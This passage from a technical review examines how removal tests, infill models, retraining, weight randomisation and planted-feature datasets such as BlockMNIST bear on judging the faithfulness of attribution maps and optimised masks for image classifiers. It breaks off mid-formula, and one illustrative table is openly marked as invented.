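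MaskDiME departs from this ideal because its loss also penalises visible differences from the original photograph and gives the classifier's term extra weight, so the bracket is no longer exactly the gradient for the new class. The random noise in each step also matters, because following the density without it could lead to cartoons instead of typical photographs, according to Karczewski and colleagues' results.

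MaskDiME uses masks differently from FIDO, to limit where a diffusion model may edit the image. At each step, Guo and colleagues update the mask to select the pixels where the classifier's gradient is strongest, between 5% and 10% of the image depending on the task, and allow changes mainly there. The rest of the image returns to a noisy version of the original. The classifier guides MaskDiME's diffusion model but not FIDO's infill model.

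The built-in pull is a disadvantage if the user wants to learn only about the classifier. Where the classifier's gradient leads towards static or an adversarial pattern, the diffusion model's gradient opposes it, so a weakness in the classifier can be missing from the final image. The pull is also towards the distribution the diffusion model learned, which may differ from that of the photographs the classifier normally receives.

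### The measurement that is missing

No published study appears to measure how probable the composites from an optimised image mask are under a density model, or how an out-of-distribution detector scores them. Lindl and colleagues' comparison of LaMa with DeepFill-v1 comes close, but it uses LIME's random masks. Optimisation selects unusual masks from a huge number of possibilities, so the resulting composites may be much less realistic than the average composite with the same infill.

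*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives each altered image an "inlier score", which estimates how well it fits the original dataset. The method combines these scores with the masks and the classifier's probabilities to produce an attribution map. It therefore accounts for differences in realism between altered images, whereas most methods treat them all as equally informative. However, it uses the score to correct the map and doesn't optimise the masks.

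*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) takes a less direct approach, using the effect of removing random pixels to estimate how much of a classifier's response comes from the strangeness of the altered picture. This measures the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar images, but a robust classifier could react very little to a composite that was extremely unlike its training data.

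Researchers have measured this more directly for other kinds of data. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a likelihood threshold to decide whether an edited text still fits the data distribution. Texts stayed within the distribution when a trained editing model replaced the important words, even for a model that had not been adapted to edited texts. Using simpler replacements, such as a mask symbol, considerably changed the ranking of attribution methods. If images behave similarly, the conclusions researchers draw from composite images depend on how well those images fit the data.

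For time series, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares altered inputs with the original data using three statistical measures. By two of these measures, one of the paper's methods produced inputs closer to the data than conventional masking did. One of the three measures, kernel density estimation, adds up small bumps of probability placed around every known example. It becomes unreliable with many variables, so it would not transfer easily to photographs.

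A study of optimised masks would need to compare their composites with composites made from random masks of the same size and smoothness, using the same infill. Otherwise an effect of blur could look like an effect of the search. The study would also need to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, since a blurred picture can have a higher density than any photograph. Another useful precaution, which Guo and colleagues take when measuring realism, is to edit one half of a dataset and compare the results with the other half, because unchanged pixels would make edited pictures look realistic if they were compared with their own originals. If optimised composites had higher logits than the random ones but were no more typical of photographs, the search would be raising the implicit density without moving the composites closer to the data.

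## What removal tests measure

Attribution methods often produce very different maps for the same photograph. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared the maps of many methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found an average correlation of 0.48 for the classifier ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny. Researchers usually run a removal test to decide which maps are more faithful. They remove pixels in the order a map ranks them and record how the classifier's output changes. The result, like that of a mask search, depends on how the classifier responds to composites.

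### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the class probability as parts of the photograph are removed one by one, starting with the part the map ranks highest. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and plots the probability as the parts are restored in the same order. If the map is right, the deletion curve should drop quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly. The score is the area under each curve, which is roughly its average height.

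Suppose a robin photograph has four parts: head, breast, branch and sky. Map A ranks them in that order, while map B ranks the branch first, then the head, breast and sky. The table shows the probability of "robin" after each step.

| Test and map | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
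| Insertion, map A | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Map A does better on both tests, since a low score is good for deletion and a high one for insertion. (Some researchers remove the lowest-ranked parts first instead. This produces the same pictures as insertion, in reverse order.)

These tests repeat the operation that mask methods optimise. A search with the deletion objective looks for a low point on a deletion curve. An extremal perturbation with an area of 10% is the smooth mask that gives the highest point at 10% on an insertion curve that uses blur as the infill and the logit as the score. If a test used the same blur and logit, a good result would mainly show that the search had worked, which the search's final score already shows. The test and the search would still differ, because a test usually needs a single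 ranking that works at every size, while the best masks for 10% and 20% need not overlap.

### The scored output

It matters which classifier output a test records, as it does in a search, because adding the same function to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities. Suppose grey patches lower every logit by 1 for each tenth of the picture they cover. The curve of the "robin" logit then drops by 5 when any half of the picture is grey, but the probability doesn't change. In general, a logit curve is the sum of a curve for the log-probability and a curve for the log of the implicit density, up to a constant. A steep drop in the logit curve can therefore mean that the classifier has changed its decision or only that the implicit density has fallen.

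Most published tests avoid this problem. Agarwal and Nguyen recorded the class probability, Chang and colleagues recorded the log-odds, and later tests generally use a probability or accuracy. Accuracy reflects the decision most directly, but it is coarse. If the class probability drops from 0.84 to 0.45, accuracy doesn't change as long as no other class exceeds 0.45.

Masks found by searching on logits can score badly in a test on probabilities. An extremal perturbation might do badly because the search was poor, or because the mask describes the implicit density, as Srinivas and Fleuret would predict. Running the test on both logits and probabilities would help separate these explanations. If the mask did well on the logit but badly on the probability, a poor search would be an unlikely cause.

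### How much the infill changes the ranking

A removal test can favour maps made with the same infill that the test uses. This is a concern for FIDO, which Chang and colleagues tested with the same GAN it uses for infill, but not for Agarwal and Nguyen's generative maps, which they tested with grey patches.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much an explanation gains from using the same infill as the test. They computed Shapley values for ResNet-50 with four kinds of infill, then tested each set with all four. The values that matched the test's infill scored best in six of eight comparisons and were within 0.002 of the best in the other two. A mismatch lowered the score by at most about 0.07, in a test where the best map scored 0.47. The worst mismatched map in that test still scored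 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the best method that does not remove pixels. Matching the infill therefore gives an unfair advantage, but it would not explain a large lead.

The infill affects the ranking more when the methods have similar scores. Blücher and colleagues show this with three common methods. Saliency uses the size of the gradient. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. The table shows how the ranking of these methods depends on the test.

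| Infill | Test | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training photograph | Deletion | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Content from a random training photograph | Insertion | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Deletion | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Insertion | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

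Integrated gradients comes first or last depending on the test, even though the maps, photographs and classifier stay the same. Blücher and colleagues then tried 40 set-ups, combining five kinds of infill, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50, on 100 ImageNet photographs. They got 17 different rankings from deletion and 23 from insertion. They point out that someone promoting a method could choose a set-up in which it ranks first.

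### The model-scope score and the remedy

To compare kinds of infill, Blücher and colleagues remove patches in random order and record the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. The average over many random orders is their "reference-out-of-model-scope" score. It equals the deletion score of a random map:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} p\big(\hat c \mid x \text{ without the first } s \text{ patches of } \pi\big)\right],$$

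where $\hat c$ is the original class, $n$ is the number of patches and $\pi$ is a random order. Despite the name, a high score is supposed to mean that the altered images are still within the model's scope.

Patches from random training photographs scored low even though they were real, apparently because they didn't fit the rest of the picture. Diffusion infill scored highest. Grey patches scored low with a standard ResNet-50 but high with one whose training included heavily altered images. Looking at an altered image therefore doesn't show whether it is unusual for a particular classifier.

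A high score is hard to interpret because the classifier may be responding sensibly to the patches that remain, or the infill may have restored evidence for the class. Blücher and colleagues describe the score as tracking how much information about the original picture the classifier can still access, which covers both cases. One of their results suggests that restoration was limited. They tested a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches and can leave some of them out. Leaving patches out adds no content, yet it gave almost the same scores as filling them in with the diffusion model. But this test used random patches, and an optimised mask could leave exactly the pixels from which an infill model can reconstruct the object.

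To fix this, they subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the difference the symmetric relevance gain. In the robin example, map A gets 0.57 − 0.30 = 0.27 and map B gets 0.44 − 0.42 = 0.02. A random map gets zero on average with any infill, because its insertion and deletion scores both equal the R-OMS score. With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 rankings, which differed mainly in the order of the weaker methods. The variance of LRP's symmetric relevance gain across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for its deletion score and 0.0128 for its insertion score.

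This makes the rankings more consistent, but not necessarily correct. The subtraction removes the general level of the probabilities, but not the effect of the infill on a particular map. In the earlier two-pixel example, the classifier uses only the first pixel, and the second matches the first 95% of the time. The correct ranking has a gain of 0.133 with independent infill and 0.013 with conditional infill, while the wrong ranking has gains of −0.133 and −0.013. Conditional infill shrinks the difference between a right and a wrong map to about a tenth, because it can usually restore the first pixel from the second.

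### Real maps and random maps

A map of random values contains no information about the classifier, so a good test should rank it below real maps. Nieradzik and colleagues checked this using 14 attribution methods and two fake ones, a random map and an edge detector. They used five classifiers on each of three datasets, for a total of 15 rankings. Deletion with black pixels put the random map last in only 2 of the 15. Insertion put it last in 11 when it started from a black image and in 12 when it started from a blurred one. On average, the random map had a slightly better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.302 versus 0.310, where lower is better).

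*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that standard tests often fail to separate real maps from random ones. It rescales each test's scores to between 0 and 1, then measures the distance between the random map's score and the average score of the real methods. When the test replaced pixels with the average colour, this distance was 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.10 for VGG and 0.07 for AlexNet. Blurring gave larger distances of 0.43, 0.42 and 0.20. The measure ignores direction, so it would also be high for a test that ranked the random map far above the real ones.

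Random maps do well on removal tests because they scatter the removed pixels over the whole picture, which can confuse a classifier whether or not those pixels mattered. The resulting drop in the classifier's score is weak evidence of how it behaves on photographs.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop occurs because the altered pictures look unlike the training photographs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%, so the pictures still contained most of the information needed to recognise the classes.

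Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test computes a map for every training and test picture and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A map scores better when this accuracy is lower. They tested 18 ways of computing maps at five levels of removal on three datasets, training five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of the picture did much better.

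ROAR largely solves the problem of strange test images, but it tests a retrained network instead of the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the original network very probably used the removed pixels too. Their experiment with artificial data shows how the two networks can differ. Each example has 16 inputs. All 16 contain a shared disturbance, and four also contain a weak signal about the label. They fitted a linear model and first removed the 12 inputs without signal, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the four inputs with signal.

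The paper treats this result as a success for ROAR. However, a linear model fitted to such data normally uses the inputs without signal to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the others. The original model's accuracy therefore fell because it depended on the 12 inputs without signal. The retrained model could manage without them because the four remaining inputs are enough to work out the disturbance. ROAR correctly identified which inputs carry the signal, but its result is misleading about which inputs the original model used.

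*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) constructs a simpler case, in which the correct label always equals the first of two independent pixels. Half the models rely on the first pixel and half on the second, and a map marks whichever pixel its model relies on. A rule that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score than the map because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label.

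They also found that ROAR tends to give blurry maps better scores. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, even though it uses only the map and so can't add information about the classifier. A supporter of ROAR could reply that blur can still make a noisy map more accurate, just as averaging repeated measurements does.

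Comparing two random maps answers this reply, because neither has any accuracy to improve. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half the picture removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 70.99% for single pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 61.95% and 5.33%. Removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the picture for a new network to recognise the bird, whereas a rectangle can hide the bird completely.

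This bias matters for optimised masks because the restrictions on the search make them smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, and extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. When that method's maps were smoothed, it did about as well as the other two, so the small lead of extremal perturbations is weak evidence that they were more faithful. All three did much better than integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a Shapley-based method, for which accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. This larger gap may reflect a real difference in faithfulness, but smoothness could account for part of it.

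### Hiding the outline of the mask

Retraining can also give a map a poor score because it is precise. If a map outlines birds exactly, removing its pixels leaves a grey silhouette, and a new network can learn to recognise birds by that shape. Accuracy then stays high even though all the bird's pixels are gone, which lowers the map's score. To address this, Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias) in 2022, which makes the mask harder to detect.

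ROAD uses noisy linear imputation, which sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. Adjacent removed pixels depend on each other, so their values have to be solved together. For instance, two missing pixels in a row between pixels of brightness 100 and 130 become 110 and 120, each the average of the pixels on either side. The noise keeps the filled area from standing out by being too smooth. Because the mask is harder to see, the test can use the original classifier without retraining, which saves 99% of the computation according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023). The survey also mentions that ROAD was motivated by the finding that ROAR ranks methods differently depending on whether it removes the most or the least relevant pixels first.

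ROAD at least tests the classifier that the map explains. But Song and colleagues found that it also gives blurry maps better scores, in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD replaces removed pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours, which can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly but fills a large gap with only a smooth gradient of colour. Scattered maps therefore score poorly even if the classifier relies on scattered pixels, as Carter and colleagues' networks could.

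### Training on masked images

Someone who controls the classifier's training can make masked images familiar by including many pictures with parts missing. The classifier then learns to treat a grey patch as unknown content. Blücher and colleagues cite Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) for this approach and note that it requires a lot of extra computation. The second ResNet-50 in Blücher and colleagues' study suggests that this can work, since its training had taught it to ignore patches of constant colour, although that training aimed at accuracy rather than explanation.

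If the owner uses the classifier that was trained on randomly masked pictures, the test and the explanation are about the same network, which isn't possible with ROAR. Masked training doesn't help with a classifier already in use, because it produces a different network that may behave differently. Training on random masks may also not prepare a classifier for optimised ones. A search selects the mask with the most extreme score, and that mask can be quite unlike those in the training pictures.

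### Adversarial changes in place of removal

Instead of removing pixels, Nieradzik and colleagues change each one by one brightness level out of 255, using the gradient to choose the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The picture looks the same, but the class probability usually drops. They then undo the changes in the order the map ranks the pixels. If the map is good, the probability should recover quickly.

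This test put the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 rankings. The probability rose or stayed level in 96.7% of the steps, compared with about 65% for insertion. Its rankings also agreed better across classifiers and datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion.

The test has a strong bias of its own, however. If $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the change, the attack raises the loss by approximately

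$$\epsilon \sum_u \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_u}\right|,$$

and undoing the change to pixel $u$ recovers approximately that pixel's term in the sum. If three pixels have gradients of size 5, 2 and 1, restoring the first recovers five eighths of the loss. To this approximation, the best possible map simply ranks pixels by the size of their gradient. Plain gradients did come second on average, behind SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture. Hooker and colleagues had found that both were no better than random under ROAR, so the two repairs contradict each other about the same methods.

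The gradient measures how the classifier responds to tiny changes. Fong and Vedaldi wanted to know something else, so they began deleting parts of photographs. The claim that the altered pictures stay close to the data is also doubtful. Nieradzik and colleagues support it by showing that the distribution of brightness values hardly changes, but Srinivas and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers respond most to faint noise that moves an image away from the set of real images. An attack that follows the gradient would mostly produce this kind of noise.

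### Painting in the second most probable class

Stratified inpainting, the method in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the 10% to 50% of the picture that a map ranks highest. The prompt is the name of the classifier's second most probable class. The map gets credit only if that class becomes the classifier's top prediction, so a grey patch that changes the prediction from a dog to "jigsaw puzzle" would not count. The test uses only the classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for ResNet-50 and VGG.

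With stratified inpainting, the distance between real maps and a random one was 0.49 for ResNet-50, 0.55 for VGG and 0.69 for AlexNet, larger than with any standard test. For a vision transformer, replacing pixels with blur or the average colour worked about as well. In a study with 22 participants and 656 responses, people mostly preferred the maps that stratified inpainting ranked first when it disagreed with a standard test. These preferences are evidence only that the test improves plausibility, since people can't see what the classifier relies on, but the paper presents them as evidence that it improves faithfulness too.

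Painting adds evidence as well as removing it. If Stable Diffusion paints a convincing cat over an empty part of the background, the classifier may switch from "dog" to "cat" even though the removed pixels were irrelevant. The test stops at 50% because Stable Diffusion often added a whole new object when it painted larger areas, but it could do the same in smaller ones. Stable Diffusion also can't paint scattered single pixels well, so the test uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This may be why the test ranks Grad-CAM and FullGrad, another gradient-based method, above SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered.

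The way the test weights each success is another problem. To set the weight, it computes a new map explaining the second class in the repainted picture, then measures the share of that map's highest-ranked pixels that lie in the repainted area or were already highly ranked for that class. A method that always marked the centre of the picture would get full weight, while one that drew a new random map each time would get only about half when each map marks 30% of the picture, because the two earlier areas together cover 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of it. Part of the gap between a method's score and the score for random maps may therefore come from the weight rather than the classifier's response.

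### Test images from a diffusion model

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, try to keep test images realistic without letting the infill add evidence for the class. Their test, FUD, keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest and fills the rest with noise, which a diffusion model gradually turns into a picture. If $y$ is the class and $c$ the step size, each step is approximately

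$$x^{t-1} = x^t + c\,\big[\nabla \log P(x^t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x^t)\big] + \sqrt{2c}\,\epsilon,$$

after which the kept pixels return to their original values. The first gradient comes from the diffusion model and leads towards realistic images. The second comes from the classifier under test, and subtracting it leads away from the class. Because a classifier's gradient on noise is meaningless, Zhu and colleagues use the second term only in the last 50 of 1,000 steps. A map scores well if the classifier stays confident as the kept area shrinks.

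They tested 11 attribution methods, none of which optimises masks, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. To check how realistic the test images were, they measured how well an out-of-distribution detector could distinguish them from ordinary photographs. The table shows the probability that the detector rates a random test image as stranger than a random photograph, so 0.5 means it can't tell them apart.

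| Test images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

For ResNet-50, FUD is only slightly better than ROAD, which needs no diffusion model. The detector uses an image's energy, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. Energy measures the implicit density over all classes, and ordinary classifiers can give noisy pictures a higher implicit density than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues may accept this because they define realism relative to the classifier, but it makes the figures weak evidence that FUD's images resemble photographs.

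Their other evidence for realism could also count against the test. When they used integrated gradients to choose which half of the pixels to keep and filled in the rest, the result had a structural similarity of 0.948 to the original photograph, where 1 means identical. The diffusion model evidently reconstructed most of what the test was supposed to remove. Integrated gradients produces scattered maps with small gaps that are easy to fill, so a classifier could stay confident no matter which half of the pixels such a map kept.

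Subtracting the classifier's gradient should limit this reconstruction, but it favours infill that fools the classifier as well as infill that hides the class. The subtraction amounts to dividing an image's density by its class probability, so an infill that the classifier gives a probability of 0.01 gets 90 times the weight of an equally realistic one with 0.9. Zhu and colleagues cite the danger of adversarial effects as one reason for not testing what happens when only the unimportant pixels remain.

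Under FUD, the classifier's confidence dropped more steadily as pixels disappeared. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the number of pixels removed and the loss of confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.69. ISA, a method that uses adversarial examples, fell from first of 11 methods on the standard insertion test to tenth under FUD, while plain gradients rose from tenth to fifth. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FUD shows which methods are more trustworthy, but a steadier drop in confidence doesn't establish that, and nobody knows which pixels the classifier relied on in these photographs.

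## Tests with a known answer, and tests that swap one model

Nobody knows which pixels a classifier relies on in an ordinary photograph, so nobody can check the result of a removal test. One alternative is to scramble the classifier's weights. If the map stays the same afterwards, it can't describe anything the classifier learned. Another is to make pictures in which only one part carries information about the class, so a correct map has to mark that part.

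### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test called parameter randomisation. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until all the weights were random. After each step, they computed new maps and compared them with the originals. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many blocks were random.

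The maps that failed had looked convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to the output of an edge detector, a fixed rule that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. An edge detector can outline a bird well, and a viewer who expects the classifier to use the bird may take the outline as confirmation.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks had become random. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the comparison ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class, but fell to about zero almost immediately when the comparison included that sign. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the content of the picture, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradient is random.

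Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave different maps than they did for networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class, although the network had learned no connection between digits and labels.

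Adebayo and colleagues didn't test optimised masks. Extremal perturbations passed the test when Fong and colleagues scrambled VGG16's weights, but they showed only example pictures and reported no measure of similarity. For this test, they also used a different objective from the one in their main experiments, which combines preservation with deletion.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports results for SEAMS, a preservation method with soft masks. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the masks from before and after scrambling all the weights had an average correlation of 0.278 and an average overlap of 0.042, where overlap is the area that both masks select divided by the area that at least one selects. The low overlap is less informative if the masks are small, because two unrelated masks that each cover 8% of a picture would overlap by about 0.04. The correlation shows that the masks depend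 heavily, but not entirely, on what the network learned.

The formula for the gradient of a mask value suggests why a mask could still favour the object after the classifier's weights are scrambled. In a search with blur, each pixel contributes the classifier's gradient multiplied by the difference between the photograph and its blurred copy. Scrambling the weights makes the classifier's gradient random but doesn't affect the difference. Suppose blurring changes the pixels of a bird's feathers by 30 brightness levels and those of the sky by 1. If the classifier's random gradients are of similar size everywhere, the mask's gradient is typically 30 times larger at the feathers. A penalty on area would then remove the sky from the mask, which could still favour the bird.

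With generative infill, the second factor becomes the difference between the photograph and the infill model's output. Replacing regions that the infill model reproduces well has little effect on any classifier, including one with random weights. The infill model could therefore affect the masks even for a classifier that has learned nothing, which makes parameter randomisation especially relevant to FIDO. Chang and colleagues mention that some gradient-based maps reflect a network's design rather than its weights, but the outline of their experiments doesn't include such a test of their own method.

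Any such test also needs a measure of how much masks vary when the classifier stays the same. *SAM* (2020) ran Fong and Vedaldi's search from random starting masks instead of the usual circle, and compared the mask from one start with those from four others. The masks differed, though less for classifiers trained to resist small disturbances. Extremal perturbations avoid this problem because their search always starts from a mask that keeps the whole picture. FIDO draws random masks in every round, so two runs can differ.

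Randomisation tests are easy to pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed full randomisation on a synthetic dataset. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. If there is only one object, maps of a trained and a random network can look alike because both trace it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomises a network from the output down.

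Parameter randomisation also can't distinguish a mask that describes the classifier's decision from one that describes the classifier's implicit density model. Random weights destroy both, so either mask should change. The test can show that an infill model isn't the only source of a mask, but a mask whose shape is half due to the infill model could still pass.

### Pictures with a planted feature

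In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) first tested gradients by training new networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful when the new networks received less than 40% of the picture. But this test, like ROAR, assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original. They made a dataset called BlockMNIST to avoid this assumption.

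Each BlockMNIST picture consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every picture, so it carries no information about the class. The trained networks classified 99.99% of new pictures correctly, and their answers almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blackened the null block. A map that marks the null block as important is therefore wrong about what determined the answer.

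The gradients of ordinary networks marked both blocks, whether the network was a ResNet-18 or a simpler one without convolutions. Shah and colleagues got the same result with other pairs of digits and with all ten. The gradients of networks trained to resist small disturbances marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the error to feature leakage, their term for when the map for one picture marks places where the digit appears in other pictures. To check this, they made a second dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks then marked only the digit. They also prove that leakage can occur in an idealised network. If each picture has ten blocks and the signal appears in just one of the first five, a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes can have a gradient that is equally large in all five and zero in the rest. A real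 network trained on a version with ten inputs showed the same pattern, although it classified every test picture correctly.

The gradient may still be right about the classifier as a mathematical function. A gradient describes how the output responds to changes in the input, and drawing a digit in the null block might well change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that the gradients reflect such hypothetical changes, but argue that this misleads someone who wants to know which part of a given picture mattered. Their argument depends on taking "the classifier" to mean its behaviour on the data, as Chang and colleagues do.

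Shah and colleagues tried five other kinds of map, including occlusion, the sliding-patch method that Agarwal and Nguyen tested. With patches of 5 or 10 pixels, occlusion also marked the null block for ordinary networks, except when the digit was always on top. Occlusion is the closest method in their study to an optimised mask, and the evidence is again a set of example pictures.

The occlusion result can be true even though blackening the whole null block hardly ever changed the answer, because a map records changes in a score even if they are too small to affect the answer. Covering only part of the block may also leave a fragment that resembles a stroke of a digit, which blackening all of it would not. If so, the map would be showing a side effect of heuristic infill. An optimised mask should do better, because a preservation search can discard the entire block while barely lowering the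 class probability.

BlockMNIST would be an easy test for masks with generative infill. Their most likely error is to select a part of the image that the classifier ignores, because the infill model can use it to reconstruct a part the classifier relies on. BlockMNIST can't reveal this error, because its null block doesn't predict the digit.

A small change would make this error visible. Suppose each picture also has a mark in one corner, either a dot or a cross. A researcher trains the classifier on pictures in which the mark is random, so it has no reason to use the mark, and confirms that it doesn't by switching the marks. The infill model learns from different pictures, in which a dot appears with a 0 and a cross with a 1 in 95% of cases. If the search keeps only the mark, the infill model will usually paint the correct digit, and the classifier will give a high score. The mark is smaller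 than a digit, so a search for the smallest sufficient region would probably select it. Because the classifier doesn't use the mark, the researcher would know that the infill model had caused the error.

Tests with planted features still have limits. BlockMNIST shows which block matters but not which strokes of the digit the network uses, so it can't distinguish between two masks that both lie within the digit. A method that succeeds on a digit and a square may still fail on photographs, where the object and its surroundings share textures and each can be predicted from the other.

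### Maps borrowed from another network

Srinivas and Fleuret first used each of their four networks' own gradients to decide which pixels to replace, then measured how accurately that network classified the altered pictures. The score-matched network and the one with the gradient penalty did best, but they may simply have been better at coping with altered pictures. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on pictures altered using different networks' gradients, and found that it was more accurate with gradients from certain other networks than with its own.

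Because the ordinary network was the only classifier, differences in accuracy could come only from the maps. Gradients from the network with anti-score-matching did worst. The CIFAR-10 results followed the same pattern as the CIFAR-100 results, though Srinivas and Fleuret present both only as graphs.

This result is a problem for anyone who uses such a test to measure faithfulness, because the highest-scoring map was computed from a different network, using nothing about the one it supposedly explained. The two networks shared their design and their training pictures. A map can apparently score well by marking what is informative about the class in those pictures, which almost any competent network will use to some extent. An accurate outline of the object, drawn by a person who had never seen the classifier, might score highest for the same reason.

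A more charitable explanation is that the ordinary network's gradients are a noisy measurement of what it uses. If both networks rely mostly on the same parts of a picture, a cleaner measurement from the other network can be a better guide to what the ordinary network uses than its own gradients. The test would then reward accuracy, but only about what the networks have in common. It would still be a poor way to find a shortcut that only one network has learned.

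Comparing two ordinary networks that differ only in their random starting weights would help, since their gradients should be about equally noisy. If each network's own map did no better on that network than the other's map did, the test would be insensitive to whatever makes the networks different. Carter and colleagues did find a large difference when they used a search to select pixels that kept one network confident. That network recognised the selected pixels far better than a second ResNet-18 did. This doesn't prove that the pixels explain the first network faithfully, because the search almost guaranteed a good result for that network.

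### Swapping one model at a time

Changing one component at a time can show what an optimised mask depends on. A researcher computes masks for a set of photographs, then repeats the search with a different infill model and the same classifier, and again with a different classifier and the original infill model. In a further run, the researcher keeps both original models but adds the same function to all the classifier's logits. How much the masks change in each run indicates which components affect them.

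The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the average overlap between the original masks and the new ones, where 1 means identical. The search uses new random draws for the first three changes and the original draws for the last.

| Invented method | Nothing but new random draws | New infill model | New classifier | Common function added to logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
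| Method B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Method C | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first column shows how much the masks vary by chance, so only values well below 0.85 in the next two columns count as an effect. Method A's masks change with the classifier and hardly at all with the infill model, as they should if they describe the classifier's decision. Method B's masks also change with the classifier, but they change nearly as much when the common function leaves every class probability the same, so they depend largely on the implicit density. Method C's masks mostly follow the infill model, so they are of little use for comparing two classifiers.

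For a method that scores probabilities or log-odds, the value of 1.00 in the last column follows from the algebra, apart from rounding errors. Only methods that score logits need the experiment, and its result depends on the function. A constant would change nothing, while an extreme function could move the masks almost anywhere. A natural choice is

$$g(x) = -\log\sum_j \exp f_j(x),$$

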